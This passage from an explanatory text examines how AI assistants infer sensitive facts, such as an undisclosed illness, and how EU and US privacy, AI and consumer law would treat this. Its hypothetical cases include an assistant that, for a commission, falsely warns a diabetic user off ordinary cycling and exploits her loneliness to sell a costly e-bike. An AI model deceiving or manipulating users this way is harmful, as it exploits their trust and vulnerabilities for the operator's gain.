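Facebook also records what other people tell Meta AI about a user, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, which compares versions of the company's privacy policy. A friend who asks Meta AI what to cook for a guest with diabetes could disclose the guest's illness, and the guest's own settings wouldn't prevent it.

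The terms are different for Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in the United States in September 2026. Muse can read email, make bookings and pay with the user's card. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that each user's agent and data sit on their own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and that users decide how much the agent can access. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, Meta says that nothing people tell Muse will reach its advertising systems.

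*Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reported that Meta trains its models on people's interactions with Muse unless they turn this off, and that some of Muse's protections don't extend to Meta AI on Facebook or Instagram. A month earlier, *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that Meta's general policy allowed it to use even data from a connected business Google account for training and ad targeting.

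Meta plans to offer a mode for Muse in which even Meta can't read the data. If outside experts can verify how it works, this would be a stronger limit than a privacy policy, because it wouldn't depend on Meta's restraint. But Meta would still have a motive to influence users. Fried quotes Mark Zuckerberg as expecting Muse to profit from "a small fee from transactions", so Meta would earn more when people buy more.

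### Google, Anthropic and Microsoft

In early 2026, when Google let Gemini use people's Gmail and Photos, Woodward wrote that Google would train on prompts and responses, after taking steps to filter or obscure personal data, but not directly on the inbox or photo library. If Gemini summarises an email and the filter misses something, personal data from that email could therefore enter training through the summary.

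Since August 2025, Anthropic has asked consumers whether it may train on their chats, and it keeps the data for up to five years if they agree. In February 2026 it said Claude would remain free of advertisements. Microsoft announced in August 2024 that it would train on consumers' conversations with its assistant, Copilot, but let them opt out. These settings restrict training but don't stop an assistant from inferring things about a user to answer their questions.

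In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers about their data, including by breaking a published promise. However, a company can usually change the promise before changing its practices.

### An illness nobody mentioned

Suppose the woman with the bicycle asks an assistant why she is always thirsty, which snacks for long rides are low in sugar, and what a blood-sugar meter costs. She never mentions diabetes, but the assistant adds "User probably has diabetes" to its memory.

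In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Personal AI Agents Face EU Data and Profiling Rules* (2026) notes that the GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated predictions about health. The regulation gives extra protection to sensitive subjects, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The question is whether a guess about one of these subjects counts as sensitive data.

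The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that data can count as sensitive if it reveals a sensitive fact indirectly. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded body to declare private interests. An ethics commission would then publish details from the declaration, including a partner's name. The court treated publishing the name as processing sensitive data because it could reveal the person's sexual orientation, even though nobody had stated it.

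Two later rulings are even closer to the diabetes case. In 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court held that the protection applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company wasn't looking for it. In 2024 it ruled that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even when the medicine is only probably for the customer. An assistant company therefore couldn't avoid the rule by arguing that the meter might be for her father.

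The line in the assistant's memory is almost certainly health data, which a company may process only under one of a few exceptions. For a commercial assistant, the realistic exception is the user's explicit consent. Under its European policy, OpenAI relies partly on legitimate interests as its legal ground for personalising its services. That ground can justify processing a preference for short answers, but it isn't among the exceptions for health data.

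The boundary of health data is much less clear. In the earlier example, skipping running videos raised the probability of a knee injury from 5% to about 10%. Treating every skipped video as a medical record would be absurd, but the rulings don't give a probability below which a clue stops being sensitive. An assistant could also avoid recording a diagnosis by keeping the three conversations and inferring diabetes afresh whenever food came up. On a literal reading of the rulings, a large part of most people's chat histories would then be health data.

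The woman can ask the company to give her a copy of her data, correct it or delete it. Correcting a guess is awkward, because if the assistant wrote "probably", the company can reply that this was a fair reading of her questions even if she is healthy. She can also move the data she provided to a competitor, but European regulators' guidance excludes what the company inferred from it. This exclusion matters less with language models than it used to, because the new assistant can read the same chats and make the same guess.

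In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that European law pays too little attention to whether a company was entitled to draw an inference at all. For high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or could damage a reputation, are hard to verify and feed into important decisions, they would require the company to justify in advance

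- why this data is an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the intended use
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference. In the diabetes case, questions about thirst might be an acceptable basis for suggesting that she see a doctor, but not for setting the price of her insurance. Judging an inference by how it is used is a better way to divide the cases than asking whether the data is sensitive in itself.

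But it would be hard to apply to assistants. To show that the inference is reliable, the company would have to find out how many of the people it flags really have diabetes, which means collecting more health data. The company also can't justify every sentence that a language model might write about millions of users. It could instead justify types of inference and use, and test each type on volunteers.

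National data protection authorities can investigate and fine companies. Unlike users and researchers, they can also demand internal records. A user who requests her data may receive less than the assistant uses. For example, Zaman and Hoque found that individual memories seemed to disappear from ChatGPT's exports.

The Digital Markets Act also restricts how the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, combine personal data. According to TechRepublic, a gatekeeper covered by the rule needs consent before combining data from several of its designated services, and must offer people who refuse an equivalent but less personalised alternative. An agent that drew on someone's Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp data could therefore need that person's consent to combine it. People may still agree because the combined version is more convenient.

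### Using the illness to sell something

Suppose the assistant also earns a commission on electric bicycles and falsely tells the woman that ordinary cycling is dangerous for people with diabetes. She buys an electric bicycle for €1,500.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or techniques people can't perceive. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A system can break the rule even if nobody intended these effects.

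The false warning is deceptive and may well have changed her decision, but significant harm is harder to show. The harm could be serious if she stops exercising out of fear. Buying a more expensive bicycle than she needed probably isn't enough, although the same trick played on a million people would cost them a great deal. Other consumer law forbids misleading sales claims and may be more useful to her.

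A companion rule bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation if the effects are similarly serious. Severe diabetes might count as a disability. Loneliness isn't listed, so the remark that her friends will forget her would be covered only if her loneliness counted as a social situation or the remark fell under the general ban.

National authorities enforce these bans, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But a regulator would have to show that the technique changed people's decisions, and that would require a controlled comparison like the one in the e-book experiment rather than a few alarming transcripts.

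Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. The woman would know she was talking to software, but the rule doesn't entitle her to know that the software had inferred an illness.

The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, even if the user consents. If Meta brought its use of AI chats to Europe, it couldn't target ads on Instagram using an illness inferred from those chats. The act also requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling.

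The same advertisement below a chatbot's answer may escape the ban, because the act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for users and disseminates it to the public. Instagram does this, but a private conversation with an assistant isn't disseminated to the public. The GDPR would still require explicit consent, but it would make sense to extend the ban to assistants, since the act was designed for feeds.

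### American state laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the woman's protection would depend on her state. The table applies four state laws to her case.

| Law | Effect in her case | Who enforces it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | The inference counts as personal information, so she can ask to see it | The attorney general and a privacy agency | Her right to limit the use of sensitive data has exceptions |
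| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Health data includes what an algorithm infers from other data, and the company needs consent unless her request makes the processing necessary | The attorney general and private lawsuits | A company may argue that a memory was necessary to help her |
| New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | A shop that uses her data to set the price of her meter must tell her so | The attorney general | The shop may still charge her more |
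| California's companion chatbot law | A chatbot that people could mistake for a human must disclose that it is AI, and its operator needs a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts | Private lawsuits | Inferring an illness remains legal |

Washington's law comes closest to covering the assistant's line about diabetes. Compliance with New York's law is hard for a shopper to check because she sees only her own price. Investigators would have to send shoppers with different histories to the same page and compare the prices they see.

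Californians have a right to limit how companies use their sensitive data, but it doesn't apply if a company collects or processes the data without the purpose of inferring characteristics about people. This exception explains why privacy policies mention that purpose. WIRED's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* reports that OpenAI promises not to use sensitive personal data to infer such characteristics, but doesn't define which data it considers sensitive. A sentence on the subject briefly disappeared from OpenAI's policy. After WIRED asked about it, OpenAI called the removal an error and added a similar sentence.

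### Profiles that users can read and move

Laws like these mostly give people rights over a profile that someone else has written. Liu and colleagues propose that users should control their own "intent layer", which an assistant would consult before dealing with shops, video feeds and other services. They call it that because it would contain instructions for serving the person as well as facts about them. It could include temporary goals, things to avoid this week, and limits on what the assistant may do without asking.

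An entry for the woman with the bicycle might look like this invented one.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | No sugary snacks in grocery orders |
| Source | She said so on 3 December |
| Applies to | Her own food, not food for guests |
| Expires | After her next blood test |
| Who may read it | The grocery service |
| What the assistant may do | Replace items under €5 without asking |

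Most of the mistakes in earlier examples come from leaving out one of these fields. The assistant that booked aisle seats had lost the source of the choice, and the observer of the coffee drinker didn't know that the tea was for a guest. Liu and colleagues point out that no single format is enough. Sentences are easy to read but hard for software to apply consistently, embeddings are good for matching but people can't correct them by hand, and simple tags are too coarse to record exceptions. They suggest combining sentences, structured fields like those in the table, and embeddings.

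If the layer were portable, a new service could help the woman without first watching her for months. She would also have less reason to stay with an assistant she disliked, because she wouldn't have to explain herself again to a new one. And she could ask a video app to stop recommending crashes, rather than hoping it would infer this correctly from the videos she skipped.

The danger is that the layer would combine data that separate companies now hold. Her video app has her viewing history, her grocer has her orders and her assistant has her questions. A thief, a court or a jealous partner who obtained the layer would get all of this in one organised profile. Companies that could never have built such a profile might also seek access to it. An insurer can't read a video platform's embeddings, but it could offer a discount to customers who share their intent layer, and people who refused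 might look as if they had something to hide.

Liu and colleagues warn that portability means little unless people can share selected parts of their profile, restrict what the recipient does with them, check how it used them and withdraw access. But withdrawal affects only future use. A shop that has copied the profile still has the copy, and one that has trained a model on it may not be able to remove it from the model.

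It would be safer to keep separate profiles and send each service only the instruction it needs. A grocer should be told "no sugary snacks", but not that the customer has diabetes. This would still involve a real loss of privacy, though a much smaller one than sharing the diagnosis, because the grocer could make inferences from the instruction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of customers have diabetes and that they are eight times as likely as others to give this instruction. The instruction would then raise the odds of diabetes from 1:19 to 8:19, or a probability of about 30%.

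A user may also ask for something that her own layer forbids, as Alice did with fast food. Liu and colleagues raise this problem in their position paper but don't solve it. Nobody has yet shown that ordinary people would maintain such a layer, and many never look for the privacy settings they already have.

### A duty of loyalty

The law requires lawyers to act in their clients' interests, rather than relying on clients to check every letter. Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies holding sensitive data about people who depend on them should have similar duties, and called such companies information fiduciaries. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed forbidding companies from processing data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

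A duty of loyalty fits assistants better than it fits video feeds, because people confide in an assistant, ask its advice and let it spend their money, much as they do with a professional. It would also cover cases that other laws miss. For example, the remark about the woman's friends would be disloyal even if it caused no significant harm under the AI Act and she had consented to personalisation.

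Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known case against requiring online companies to owe their users a duty of loyalty in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors of American companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a company that depends on targeted advertising can't also put its users first. They feared that a vague duty would make such companies look trustworthy and distract from stronger remedies, such as breaking them up or banning the business model. The argument about shareholders isn't decisive, since law firms and banks also have owners and still owe duties to clients. The conflict between users' interests and advertising revenue is real, and a similar conflict remains when an AI agent earns fees on purchases instead.

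Another objection is that a loyal assistant has to know what is good for its user. As Sen pointed out, this can differ from what the user chooses. A broad duty of loyalty could push companies to override users' choices for their own good, or to infer even more about users to serve them properly.

A narrow duty would avoid much of this, because it is easier to recognise a betrayal than to define someone's welfare. Liu and colleagues suggest conditions for commercial assistants that could be a starting point. Users should be able to tell when someone has paid for a recommendation, and no payment should override a limit the user has set. Another rule could forbid assistants from using an inferred illness or weakness to sell anything.

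A regulator could check for paid favouritism by requiring the company to rerun a sample of requests with the commissions removed. If a €1,500 bicycle drops from first place to fifth, the commission had raised its ranking. The test wouldn't detect an assistant that recommends the right bicycle to someone who only needed her gears fixed, though a company paid a fee on every purchase would profit from that sale too.
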